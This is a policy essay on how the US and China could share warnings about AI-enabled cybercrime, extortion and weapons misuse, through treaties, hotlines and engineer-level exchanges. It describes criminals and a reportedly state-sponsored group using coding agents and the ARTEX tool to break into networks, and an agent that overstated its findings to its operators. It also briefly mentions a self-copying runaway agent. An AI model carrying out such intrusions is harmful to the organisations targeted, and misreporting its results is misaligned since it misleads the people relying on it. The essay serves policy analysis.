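Extortion is the best-documented form of misuse. In August 2025 Anthropic disclosed that one criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The agent looked for weak networks, chose which files to copy, and used the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, in some cases more than $500,000.

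Extortion can become an attack on infrastructure without anyone planning it. In 2021, before capable AI agents existed, the DarkSide gang locked office computers at Colonial Pipeline, which led the company to shut a pipeline that carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. With AI agents, a small gang can try to extort many utilities at once. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years (NCSC, *Cyber chief*).

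AI help with biological or chemical weapons could do the most harm, but there is far less evidence of it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, yet when it sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993 it hurt nobody, partly because it had grown a harmless vaccine strain. With a good AI model, the cult might have caught the mistake. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by participants in an unofficial US-China dialogue, Kyle Chan worries most about AI tools for designing proteins and viral vectors, modified viruses that carry genes into cells. He adds that AI could help a group disperse a pathogen, a step that otherwise limits such attacks. Public cases are scarce and unclear. Nobody had confirmed, for example, that AI was involved in the alleged ricin plot in India.

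The United States and China both have reason to fear these groups. In November 2023, the LockBit ransomware gang attacked the New York arm of ICBC, China's largest bank, and disrupted trading in US Treasury bonds. Zheng Lefeng, one of the Chinese contributors to the Brookings collection, argues that cooperating against such groups is easier than cooperating on military or economic matters because neither side has to restrain its own AI development. Bessent's proposed protocol of May 2026 appealed for the same reason.

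### Evidence from autumn 2026

Much of the recent evidence concerns ARTEX, a program that turns a goal typed in ordinary language into commands for AI agents, which then break into networks. A developer known as "Autumn-27" released it in July 2026 for authorised security tests. Criminals were using it by August, according to an FBI alert reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026). Some intruders went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. One campaign took the personal data of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Another compromised customers of a cloud backup service and led to attempted logins at more than 2,250 connected organisations.

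The developer withdrew ARTEX on 8 October, but copies and a commercial version remained available. ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November. About 90% first appeared after the withdrawal. Some panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers, so the count measures the tool's spread rather than the number of attackers.

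Britain has seen a similar change. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It named ARTEX and five similar tools, and said such attacks were cheap largely because attackers could combine freely available tools with cheap open models or illegally resold model access. Three weeks earlier, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of software flaws being discovered (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The agency may have needed about two months to recognise the trend. It stressed that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

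Japan has published the most detailed figures. Companies there must report a leak of personal data within three to five days of discovering it. The privacy regulator received 830 reports of unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to *Double Trouble* (2026), by the staff of Nippon.com. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for all of September. The rate rose from about 10 a day to about 52. The 2,094 reports between April and mid-October exceeded the 1,256 in the whole previous fiscal year.

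These numbers probably overstate the rise in separate attacks, since one break-in at a cloud provider can lead many of its customers to file reports. But they also leave out financial and telecommunications companies. The link to AI is an inference. Nippon.com's staff write that many of the breaches are "thought to be" the work of people using AI tools, but the regulator does not count those breaches separately.

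On 5 December the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure sectors worldwide, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. The bureau did not identify the attackers or announce any arrests (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). Earlier that week, the American cyber agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

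The British, Japanese and American reports together make a sharp rise very likely, but they do not show how much of it criminals caused. According to Martin, the FBI has found both criminals and state-sponsored groups using ARTEX, so an official cannot tell which channel to use just from finding the tool on a hospital's network.

### From a server address to a suspect

Suppose a gang uses ARTEX to extort hospitals in Ohio, and investigators trace the attack to a rented server in Germany. A call between the two governments might get the server switched off. But to find the gang, the FBI needs the server's logs and the records on the customer who rented it before someone deletes them.

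The Budapest Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on cybercrime from 2001, provides a procedure for this. Each member names a contact point that police in other member countries can reach 24 hours a day, seven days a week. The American request would go through three steps:

1. The American contact point asks its German counterpart to preserve the data. The request names the investigating authority, the suspected crime and the records it needs, and states that a formal request will follow. German police then have the hosting company keep the records for at least 60 days. Germany can agree quickly because nobody hands over the contents yet.
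2. The two sides identify the account. If the logs show that someone controlled the server through a Dutch provider, Germany discloses enough traffic data to identify that provider, and the Americans send the Netherlands a request too. Customer records may contain a name, a payment card or the addresses from which the customer logged in. They may also be false, or belong to someone whose identity the gang stole.
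3. The US Justice Department sends a formal request for mutual legal assistance, which asks Germany to obtain the evidence under German law and hand it over. Germany may refuse if it considers the offence political or thinks that helping would harm its sovereignty or security.

The third step is slow. A 2014 Council of Europe assessment found that answers to such requests typically took 6 to 24 months. The procedure can therefore lead to a conviction, but it is too slow to stop an intrusion that takes three hours. The convention also lets a country share information from its own investigations without waiting for a request, which is the treaty's closest equivalent to an incident notification.

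The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, has a similar round-the-clock network and similar rules for preserving data. It is not yet in force because it needs 40 ratifications. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counted 96 signatories but only three ratifications in early December. Russia, which first proposed the treaty, planned to submit it to its parliament by the end of 2026, with reservations, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*.

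| Arrangement | United States | China | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention | Member | Not a member | Yes, since 2004 |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime | Has not signed | Signed in 2025 | No |
| US–China agreement on legal assistance | Party | Party | Yes, since 2001 |
| Interpol | Member | Member | Yes |

Neither convention applies between the United States and China. If the gang's server were in Shanghai, American police would have to rely on Interpol, direct contacts and the bilateral agreement, under which the two justice ministries exchange formal requests. Political disputes can interrupt even this cooperation, as in August 2022, when China suspended legal assistance in criminal matters and cooperation against cross-border crime because Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan.

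AI gives the United States and China more reason to want each other's records. ARTEX has no model of its own, so users connect it to one they choose. Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's inexpensive Flash family, were the most common in the attackers' installations that investigators analysed, according to an FBI alert reprinted by JC Post. If a gang used DeepSeek's own service, the company might hold the gang's instructions and payment details, and only Chinese authorities could order it to hand them over. Chinese police would have the same problem with a gang that used an American model. The two governments could therefore trade records, though these would be of little use if the gang had bought access from a reseller.

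### Exchanges between engineers and between companies

Engineers can often help without knowing who the attacker is. National computer emergency teams send one another suspicious internet addresses, digital fingerprints of files and descriptions of how an intruder behaves. They usually attach a colour-coded Traffic Light Protocol label to show how widely the recipient may share the information. The recipient can start defending its networks at once, without a court order or a judgement about motive.

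The FBI's December warning contains the kind of material such teams exchange. It lists about 100 internet addresses and several traces ARTEX may leave, such as the word "artex" in the name a program gives when it contacts a website. The FBI advises organisations to check the addresses before blocking them, because a cloud company may since have given an attacker's old address to an innocent customer. A Chinese hospital could use this list as easily as an American one. Defenders in any country can also use the NCSC's public guide, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. The NCSC found that current tools make a lot of noise on a network, which helps defenders, but expects that future ones may be stealthier. A private exchange between the two countries' teams would be most valuable in the days before a warning like the FBI's is ready to publish.

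AI companies can add information from their own account records. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities with one another, but the forum has no Chinese members. When an American company closes a gang's account, the gang can therefore move to a Chinese service whose staff have had no warning, and a gang expelled from a Chinese service can likewise move to an American one.

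Chan suggests that the two countries share examples of prompts and outputs, patterns of behaviour and, where possible, the identities of those involved. Patterns of behaviour are the easiest to start with. Names raise privacy problems, and a company that passes on a wrong name may get an innocent customer banned everywhere. Prompts that defeat safeguards are as risky to share here as in a government's notification.

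### What happened to the 2015 agreement

The United States and China have tried to cooperate against cybercrime before. On 25 September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that each country would respond promptly to the other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity. Each would also investigate cybercrimes and collect electronic evidence, consistent with its own laws. They also agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage. Ministers would review the work twice a year, and officials could use a hotline to escalate problems in handling requests.

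The hotline thus mainly supported police work. If American investigators had waited weeks for Chinese logs, a senior official could use it to ask about the delay. The AI channel of 2026 would instead be mainly for warning the other side of an attack.

The ministers met in December 2015, June 2016 and December 2016. They agreed on guidelines for requesting help, held a tabletop exercise and set up the hotline. They also kept a joint status report on individual cases, which let each side see what had happened to its requests. By the third meeting, they were prioritizing hacking and online fraud, and also planned to work on child abuse images and on drug and firearm sales on hidden websites. The public summaries do not show how many arrests or convictions followed, or how often anyone used the hotline.

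One case showed how such cooperation can make it harder to tell crime from state activity. In 2015 the United States discovered that hackers had stolen records on 21.5 million people from the Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal workforce. The director of national intelligence called China the leading suspect. After the first ministerial meeting, Chinese state media reported that an investigation had found the theft to be an ordinary crime. China had reportedly arrested some hackers, and the arrests may have been genuine, but American officials had no independent way to check that these people had committed the theft or that they had acted alone.

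The effect of the promise about trade secrets is also hard to judge. The security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that successful intrusions by groups based in China had fallen sharply, but that the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. Reforms in the Chinese military and earlier American indictments may explain part of the decline.

The arrangement lapsed without either side formally ending it. The first Trump administration replaced the meetings with a broader Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue, which met once, in October 2017. By then relations were deteriorating over trade. In November 2018 a senior NSA official, Rob Joyce, said China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. A month later American prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers with stealing secrets in association with China's security ministry.

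The history supports separating shared risks from state attacks, as Elmgren and Koh recommend. The 2015 deal put routine police work in the same agreement as a promise not to steal trade secrets, so a dispute over the promise also endangered the police work. But the Obama administration had been preparing sanctions over commercial theft in the weeks before Xi's visit, and this threat probably helped persuade China to sign. A channel covering only criminals might survive longer, but it would give Beijing less reason to put effort into it. Separation alone would not have saved the cooperation, since China suspended police work in 2022 over Taiwan, a dispute unrelated to cybercrime.

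### Weapons and Resolution 1540

For biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, both governments already have binding duties. The UN Security Council, with American and Chinese votes, adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004. It requires every country to:

- refrain from supporting non-state actors that try to develop, acquire or use such weapons or the means to deliver them;
- pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to do this, or to assist or finance it;
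- secure the relevant materials, and control their export and movement across borders.

A state that knowingly gave a terrorist group a model to help it build a biological weapon would very probably violate the first duty. It is less clear how the duties apply to a private developer. The third duty covers "related materials", which include technology only if a treaty, an international arrangement or a national control list covers it. A general-purpose chatbot may not be on any list, but governments can change that. In June 2026, for example, the US government issued an export control order restricting foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, according to Brookings. It later lifted the controls on Fable 5 but kept the stronger Mythos 5 limited to approved American users.

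Resolution 1540 also does not require countries to warn one another that a particular model has started giving out dangerous knowledge, though they do report to a Security Council committee on their laws and controls. A notification would provide that warning.

Suppose American testers find that a widely used open-weight model can guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus. They could tell Beijing what kind of virus is involved, how confident they are, and which orders for equipment or genetic material need closer checks. Chinese officials could then alert laboratories and companies that make DNA to order, and health officials could watch for unusual cases. The message should leave out the testers' prompts and the model's answers. Even the model's name is sensitive, because if it leaked, terrorists would know which model to download. But without the name, Chinese engineers could not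 check the finding or ask hosting companies to remove the model.

The case for using a crisis line is stronger here than in ordinary cybercrime, because people could die during the wait for a formal request and there may be no suspect to investigate yet. If the testers have also found a suspect, they should send the name to the police separately, so that doctors and laboratories don't have to wait while lawyers examine the evidence.

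### Proposals and obstacles

Chan proposes that the two governments agree on common guidelines for what models should refuse to do, so that criminals could not simply switch to the less restrictive country's models. Chan also proposes that they share information about people who try to misuse AI and set up emergency lines, partly for cases in which a non-state group makes its attack look like the work of the other country.

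Qi Haotian, another Chinese contributor, would start smaller, with similar safeguards in each country on answers to chemical and biological questions, a few technical exchanges, and joint exercises in unofficial dialogues. The July commentary from Brookings is also cautious, recommending an exchange of testing methods and safeguards instead of bargaining, and calling agreed red lines on non-state misuse too ambitious for now. This caution seems justified for common rules, but the two countries' police can ask for a server's logs before their governments agree on what every model should refuse.

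The first obstacle is that some states shelter hackers. After the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, the United States pressed Moscow to act against ransomware gangs. In January 2022 Russia's security service arrested 14 alleged members of the REvil gang, saying it had acted at American request. The arrests showed that Russia could find a gang quickly when it wanted to. Within weeks Russia invaded Ukraine, and the cooperation collapsed. Better procedures can't make a government willing to act, but they can record who asked for help, when, and what came of it, as the joint status report did after 2015.

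A second concern is that governments could use the UN convention to violate human rights. The convention lets them exchange electronic evidence about any crime punishable by at least four years in prison, even if the crime has little to do with computers. If criticising the government carries such a sentence in one country, its police could ask another country for a critic's emails. The convention allows states to refuse requests they believe are meant to punish someone for their political opinions, but a government friendly to the one asking might comply anyway.

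The treaty's scope may grow before anyone has used it. In *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, Anjum and Abdalla (2026) report that China has proposed a protocol that would criminalize deliberately spreading false information using AI, and that Russia's version would add extremism and wider surveillance. The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand have urged restraint. Anjum and Abdalla point out that the convention is technologically neutral, so a break-in can be a crime under it whether or not the intruder uses AI. Prosecuting the people who use ARTEX therefore doesn't require an AI protocol. Propp reports that a UN meeting in January will consider whether to negotiate such a protocol.

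An incident channel could avoid most of this problem by carrying server addresses and file fingerprints, and leaving requests for people's identities to the courts. A server address can sometimes lead to a person, but giving an official only the address of a machine attacking a hospital reveals much less than giving them the contents of a dissident's inbox.

Open-weight models are the hardest obstacle to overcome, because no company can switch off a copy that a gang has downloaded. Common guidelines would affect only future releases. Zheng contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, whose scarce materials governments could control. Zheng concludes that Washington and Beijing cannot manage on their own, because criminals will use whichever country regulates least. Brookings advises the United States not to use the talks to press China to abandon open models, since Beijing would see this as an attempt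 to hold back its AI industry. Brookings suggests joint research on making the models safer instead.

A gang with its own copy of a model still needs other things that companies and police can cut off. It needs chips to run the model, a network to reach its victims and a way to turn the ransom into money it can spend. A group that wants a biological weapon has to obtain the organism or its DNA. When no one can recall the model, a warning is more useful if it goes to the hosting companies, banks and laboratories that can still refuse to serve these groups.

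## Attacks attributed to a state

Investigators who ask another government for a server's logs are assuming that it wants the culprit caught. If American investigators conclude that a Chinese security service ran the server, they would be asking the suspect, which could refuse, stall or warn the hackers. Such cases would fall to the "other mechanisms" that Elmgren and Koh mention but don't name. Governments can already punish an attacker in several ways, and they have a few lines for talking to it. Diplomats set up most of these lines for hacking or military crises, before AI agents were a concern.

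### From private protest to self-defence

A government that blames another for an attack has six main responses, each with its own legal threshold.

| Response | What the accusing government does | Legal threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Private protest | Its leaders or diplomats tell the other side to stop | None; a government may protest on suspicion alone |
| Public attribution | It names the attacker, often together with allies | No binding rule requires it to publish evidence, though UN members have agreed that accusations should be substantiated |
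| Indictment | Prosecutors charge named people | In US federal cases, a grand jury must find probable cause that the person committed a crime |
| Sanctions | It freezes assets, forbids business dealings and refuses visas | The country's own law; in the United States, the target must usually fit criteria in an executive order that rests on a declared national emergency |
| Countermeasures | It breaks a legal obligation that it owes the attacker | The attacker must have broken international law first, and the response must be proportionate and stop short of force |
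| Self-defence | It uses force | The victim must face an "armed attack" under Article 51 of the UN Charter, and its response must be necessary and proportionate |

Expelling diplomats is unfriendly but lawful, as are most sanctions, so a government can do either without showing that the attacker broke international law. Countermeasures, such as disabling servers inside the attacker's country, would normally be illegal and are excused only if the attacker broke the law first. Under the International Law Commission's articles, the victim must first call on the other state to stop, unless it has to act urgently to protect its rights. A victim that takes countermeasures against the wrong country has itself broken the law. Mistakes therefore do more harm as the response gets harsher, from a protest that a government can apologise for to a use of force that may start a war.

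In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice reserved the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force. Many governments judge a cyberattack by comparing its effects with those of ordinary weapons. By that standard, using an AI agent to open a dam and drown a town could justify force in response, but using one to copy a ministry's files could not. International law has no general ban on spying, and governments disagree about whether entering a foreign network violates a country's sovereignty. A victim of AI-run espionage can protest, charge people and impose sanctions with little legal risk, but the legal case for countermeasures would be weak.

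### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-known AI attack attributed to a state is an espionage case. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that hackers were using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations. Over the next ten days it closed their accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. In November it published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002.

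The group targeted about 30 organizations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group had broken into a few of them.

The company estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, then approved the main decisions, such as when to move from looking at a network to breaking in and which data to take. In one sequence, the model worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. The model sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

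The percentages measure effort and are weak evidence of responsibility. The hackers picked the victims and authorised the break-ins, so the case clearly meets the test of human intent, unlike the Hugging Face incident.

The link to the Chinese state is harder to assess. Anthropic made the attribution with "high confidence", according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). American intelligence agencies define that phrase, but a private company can use it as it likes. Anthropic described the group as well resourced and professionally coordinated, and found signs that it had passed its access to other teams once it had the intelligence it wanted. This fits a state operation, but it would also fit a large criminal group that sells access. The hackers mostly used publicly available tools, which reveal little about who used them. The choice of targets is perhaps better evidence, since government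 agencies and chemical companies interest spies more than extortionists. Anthropic presumably also had account, payment and connection records, but it published nothing that ties the group to a particular Chinese agency, so outsiders cannot verify the state link.

Anthropic's report does not include a reply from the Chinese government, which generally denies accusations of state hacking, and a denial would be as hard to check as the accusation.

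An incident channel would have done little good here. The hackers were using Anthropic's own service, so the company could stop them by closing their accounts, without China's help. If the attribution is right, a message to Beijing in the first days would also have alerted the people behind the operation that they had been found, while Anthropic was still working out how far it reached. The victims needed a warning, and Anthropic could give them one directly.

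If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, American officials would have had to block the attacks one network at a time or pressure Beijing.

### Three lines between Washington and Moscow

The United States and Russia once built a set of channels for exactly this kind of suspicion. In June 2013, Presidents Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin agreed on three lines for cyber incidents, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2013) describes:

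- **Emergency teams:** The two countries' computer emergency teams would regularly exchange technical details of malware and other threats that seemed to come from each other's territory.
- **Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers:** Each government could send a formal inquiry about an incident "of national concern" over their existing arms control link, which dated from 1987 and had staff on duty around the clock.
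- **A direct voice line:** The White House's cybersecurity coordinator could call the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council to manage a crisis.

This design did not exclude state attacks. It separated messages by what the sender wanted, rather than by who was responsible, as Elmgren and Koh propose. An American engineer could tell a Russian engineer that a server in Moscow was attacking a power company without deciding whether the Russian state was involved, because anyone can rent a server there. If officials did suspect the state, they could ask a formal question over the second line, and the engineers could in principle keep talking.

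### The warnings of 2016

Three years later, the United States accused Russia of hacking Democratic Party organisations and leaking their emails to influence the presidential election. The Senate Intelligence Committee later investigated the American response and counted at least five direct warnings to Moscow before the vote. Secretary of State John Kerry delivered one to his Russian counterpart, Sergey Lavrov. The dates of the others are public.

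| Date in 2016 | Who delivered the warning | Russia's reply |
|---|---|---|
| 4 August | CIA director John Brennan, to the head of Russia's security service, the FSB | Denial, and a charge that Washington did the same to Russia |
| 5 September | Obama, to Putin at the G20 summit in Hangzhou | Denial |
| 7 October | National security adviser Susan Rice, to the Russian ambassador, with a letter for Putin | Denial about a week later, with a reminder that Russia was a nuclear power |
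| 31 October | American officials, over the cyber hotline | Denial, and a claim that Russia was a victim too |

NBC News, the source for the date of the last warning, reported that the message went over the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center link. People call this link the "red phone", but it sends emails and attachments. According to a senior official, part of the message read: "International law, including the law for armed conflict, applies to actions in cyberspace."

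Nobody had used the hotline for a cyber incident before. Rice told the Senate Intelligence Committee that she did not regard using it as an escalation. Russian officials often complained that the Americans had not raised a matter through official channels, and a hotline message removed that excuse. Each side sent four messages, but only three of the eight had any substance, including one in which the United States added technical details about the hacking.

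The first message also shows how hard it is to sort incidents by culprit. On 7 October, American intelligence officials had said they were confident that the Russian government had directed the email thefts. In the same statement, they said they could not yet attribute the scanning of several states' election systems to that government, although most of it came from a Russian company's servers. The hotline message covered both. Under Elmgren and Koh's rule, the thefts would have had to be raised elsewhere while the scanning stayed on the channel, and two sets of officials would have written to Moscow about what might be one operation.

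*One day after senior intelligence official leaks details of red phone call* (2016), a post on the blog emptywheel, quotes an NBC report in which a senior intelligence official called the message "muddled", with no clear line and no clear consequences. Emptywheel was more alarmed that an official had leaked criticism of a hotline exchange at all. The concern is fair, because a government will write less frankly if it expects its messages to appear in the press. The vagueness about consequences was partly deliberate. According to Rice, Obama had left them ambiguous in Hangzhou to suggest a wide range of options, and the letter of 7 October was more specific about the damage Russia's economy could suffer.

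It is also unclear whether the warnings worked. Rice and her colleague Avril Haines believed the warnings had some deterrent effect, because they saw no sign of further hacking or vote tampering before the election. But the Senate Intelligence Committee later found that Russian military intelligence officers had probed county election websites as late as October. Days before the election, the officers sent more than 100 malicious emails to election officials in Florida. Russia may have held back from changing votes because of the warnings, or may never have planned to change them.

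Most of the punishment came after the election. On 29 December, the United States expelled 35 Russian officials, closed two Russian compounds and sanctioned nine organisations and people, including Russia's two main intelligence agencies. Obama first had to expand an April 2015 executive order to cover election interference, as the Congressional Research Service's *Russia and the U.S. Presidential Election* explains. Officials had other sanctions ready, but could not link the proposed targets to the 2016 campaign.

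Agencies also had their own interests to protect. According to Rice, the State Department feared that Russia would expel American diplomats in return. Intelligence officials disliked naming Russian agencies in a sanctions order, and the Pentagon and the NSA worried that retaliating in cyberspace would reveal their methods.

### The UN directory of contacts

Most countries have no special line to Moscow, Washington or Beijing, but the UN has a directory of contact points they can use for cyber incidents. Governments agreed to create it in 2022 to make states' behaviour more transparent and predictable, according to UNIDIR's *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory* (2025). Countries can name both a diplomatic and a technical contact. The UN asked for names in January 2024, and 92 countries had supplied them by 9 May (Digital Watch's *Global POC directory established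 by OEWG on ICT security*, 2024). The UN then planned a "ping" test to see who responded, and a simulation exercise for early 2025 (Digital Watch's *UN Cyber OEWG to host simulation exercise for states*).

Suppose an AI agent attacks hospitals in Kenya from servers in Brazil, and Kenyan investigators find signs that a third country's intelligence service rented the servers. Kenyan officials could use the directory to find whom to contact in Brazil and the third country. But the directory would not make either country answer, and a ping test shows only that someone read a harmless email.

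The working group that created the directory finished in 2025. Its successor, the Global Mechanism, is a permanent body under the UN General Assembly, with yearly plenary sessions and two thematic groups, according to CADE's *OEWG 2021-2025 adopts its Final Report*. The Mechanism held its first substantive session in July 2026, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the first thematic meetings for 7 to 11 December. NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reports that Russia called at the July session for legally binding agreements, improvements to the directory, and UN cyber exercises.

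Vanuatu's delegate complained that the same few officials often have to run all of a small country's channels, and asked for clear guidance on what each is for. According to a United Nations transcript, the delegate argued that confidence comes from "the certainty of what happens when one is used", not from the number of channels. The United States and China have far more officials than Vanuatu, but they are about to add an AI channel to several existing lines and have not published any such guidance.

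### How Washington and Beijing have used their hotlines

The United States and China have had a leaders' hotline since 1998 and the Defense Telephone Link, between their militaries, since 2008. The public record of both is poor.

| Year | Occasion | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | Calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered |
| 2001 | An American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan | Calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered |
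| 2009 | Chinese ships surrounded an American surveillance ship | The phone rang unanswered, and officials talked about 24 hours later |
| 2020 | China feared an American attack before the US election | American defence leaders reassured their Chinese counterparts |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan | China cancelled related military talks and left the defence link dormant |
| 2023 | An American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon | China's defence minister declined the call |

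Elmgren and Koh cite the failures of 1999, 2001, 2022 and 2023 as evidence that politics disrupts the existing lines. The table probably makes the lines look worse than they are, because most crisis communications are classified, as Ruhl notes, and an unanswered call is more likely to reach the press than a successful one.

The defence link's rules are also more flexible than its reputation suggests. Calls normally require 48 hours' notice, but the Department of Defense's *Military Crisis Notification Mechanism for Use of the Defense Telephone Link* (2015), agreed by both sides, lets either side request a call without notice in a crisis. If the requested official is unavailable, the other side may offer someone else. The recipient should reply within 24 hours, which is still too slow for an agent that copies itself every six hours. But the rules were not the reason China's minister did not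 take the call in 2023. The Chinese defence ministry's explanation was that the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for dialogue.

Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* gives two reasons for such refusals. China's political leaders prefer to consult one another slowly before anyone speaks, so generals cannot talk on their own authority. The leaders also suspect that Americans use hotlines to avoid the consequences of a provocation. David Sedney, who negotiated the military line for the Pentagon, recalled that Chinese staff answered test calls and thanked the Americans for holiday greetings. He said that when the subject was sensitive, the staff promised to check with their leaders, but nothing happened afterward.

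The 2020 case is the most encouraging. That September, American airmen trained with drones while wearing patches that showed a drone over a red map of China. Chinese media took this as preparation for war, and rumours spread that President Trump might start a crisis to win re-election. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Were the US and China really on the brink of war*, Defense Secretary Mark Esper reassured Chinese officials through back channels. General Mark Milley reportedly called his Chinese counterpart on 30 October. Ruhl reports that Milley used the defence link and said, "If we're going to attack, I'm going to call you ahead of time."

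That call gave Chinese leaders welcome news and required nothing of them. In 1999, 2001 and 2023, they were angry about something the United States had just done. The American message in 1999 was that the embassy bombing had been an accident, the kind of message an AI incident channel would exist to carry. A warning about a runaway American AI agent might therefore get an answer if the agent has not yet harmed anyone in China, and might not if it has. An accusation of a state attack would be even less welcome, because the sender would be asking the recipient to admit something.

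Military contacts have improved since the balloon incident. In May 2024, the two defence ministers met in Singapore and discussed a crisis communications working group (Teng and Abbugao (2024)). In November 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the two countries would set up direct military channels, according to the Associated Press' *US and China agree to set up direct military communication channels*. The working group held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) reports that the group discussed additional channels. The Chinese defence ministry stressed avoiding "misunderstanding and miscalculation", according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026).

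The memorandum on military crises that the two presidents promised in September has progressed more slowly. On 15 November, the Russian magazine Profile, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that the two sides were still negotiating it and that disagreements inside the US administration were delaying it. These talks matter for AI because Elmgren and Koh's "other mechanisms" would presumably include military ones whenever a state's AI attack looked like the start of a war.

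### Should an AI channel cover state attacks?

Elmgren and Koh do not explicitly say why they leave out state attacks, but their concerns about politics and about exchanging intelligence both suggest reasons to do so.

The worry about revealing intelligence is real but manageable. In 2016, American officials based their first hotline message partly on a statement they had already published, and they chose which technical details to add. The record supports the worry about politics less than one might expect. Russia denied everything in 2016 but kept replying, so the accusation did not end communication at once. China's silences followed a bombing, a collision, a visit and a balloon, not accusations of hacking. Excluding state attacks from notifications would remove one cause of trouble, but probably not the biggest one.

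A better reason to exclude state attacks from the channel is that a government that ordered an attack will not disconnect its own servers because an engineer asks, and the officials who run the channel can't force it to.

Some experts would include more. The industry analyst Paul Triolo, quoted by Brookings, suggests a "crisis management mechanism" in which the two governments set red lines on AI-enabled cyber operations, theft of models, biosecurity, military escalation and use by non-state groups. American officials may be inclined to agree. Before the September talks, they planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with Beijing, according to The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports*. Chinese experts also disagree with one another. One, quoted in AI Safety in China's *China US launch AI dialogue*, includes cyberattacks, incident reporting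 and early warning among the subjects for talks. Another, quoted by China Daily, would limit cooperation to shared risks such as AI-enabled cybercrime and attacks by non-state groups.

Triolo proposes both a line for discussing state attacks and a set of red lines. The 2013 agreement shows that rivals can set up such a line, but red lines are harder. In Hangzhou in 2016, Obama chose not to specify what he would do, even though he was confident about who was responsible. Washington and Beijing's clearest red line in cyberspace was their 2015 promise not to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage, which depended on the thief's purpose. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, observes in *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* that neither side trusts the other to judge intent. A red line on model theft would have the same weakness if it banned theft for commercial gain but allowed theft for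 espionage. A ban on all model theft would be clearer, but intelligence services on both sides would resist it.

Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the talks to go beyond crisis management. According to Brookings, he thinks they should aim for safety agreements that would probably place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. He would keep export controls out of the talks and tighten them separately. The hotline record can't show whether such constraints would work, because hotlines don't limit what either side can do. The closest precedent is again the 2015 promise, which neither side could enforce. Kimmel adds that Beijing may see such a deal as a covert attempt to contain it, and that it is reluctant to offer the transparency that arms control needs.

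The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* takes nearly the opposite view. It supports crisis channels but warns American negotiators against binding commitments, noting that the Cold War hotline was valuable for communication, not for producing arms control treaties. That seems right, at least for the incident channel. Limits on development might prevent some incidents, but negotiators could argue about them for years, and both countries need a way to report a runaway agent in the meantime.

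In their Brookings commentary, Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander expect less than Triolo or McGuire. They would start with the exchange of testing methods and leave red lines until the two sides trust each other more. They would perhaps add a promise to contact each other between meetings when something urgent happens, which is close to a notification channel.

A small survey by Kimmel supports their modesty. He asked seven former American officials with experience of US–China talks to rate twelve topics. They gave only two a better than even chance of productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. Six people from unofficial dialogues on AI safety were more hopeful than the former officials about nearly every topic. When Kimmel combined feasibility with importance, chemical and biological threats, non-state groups and nuclear risk ranked highest.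 He found most of the participants through his own contacts, so the results are only suggestive.

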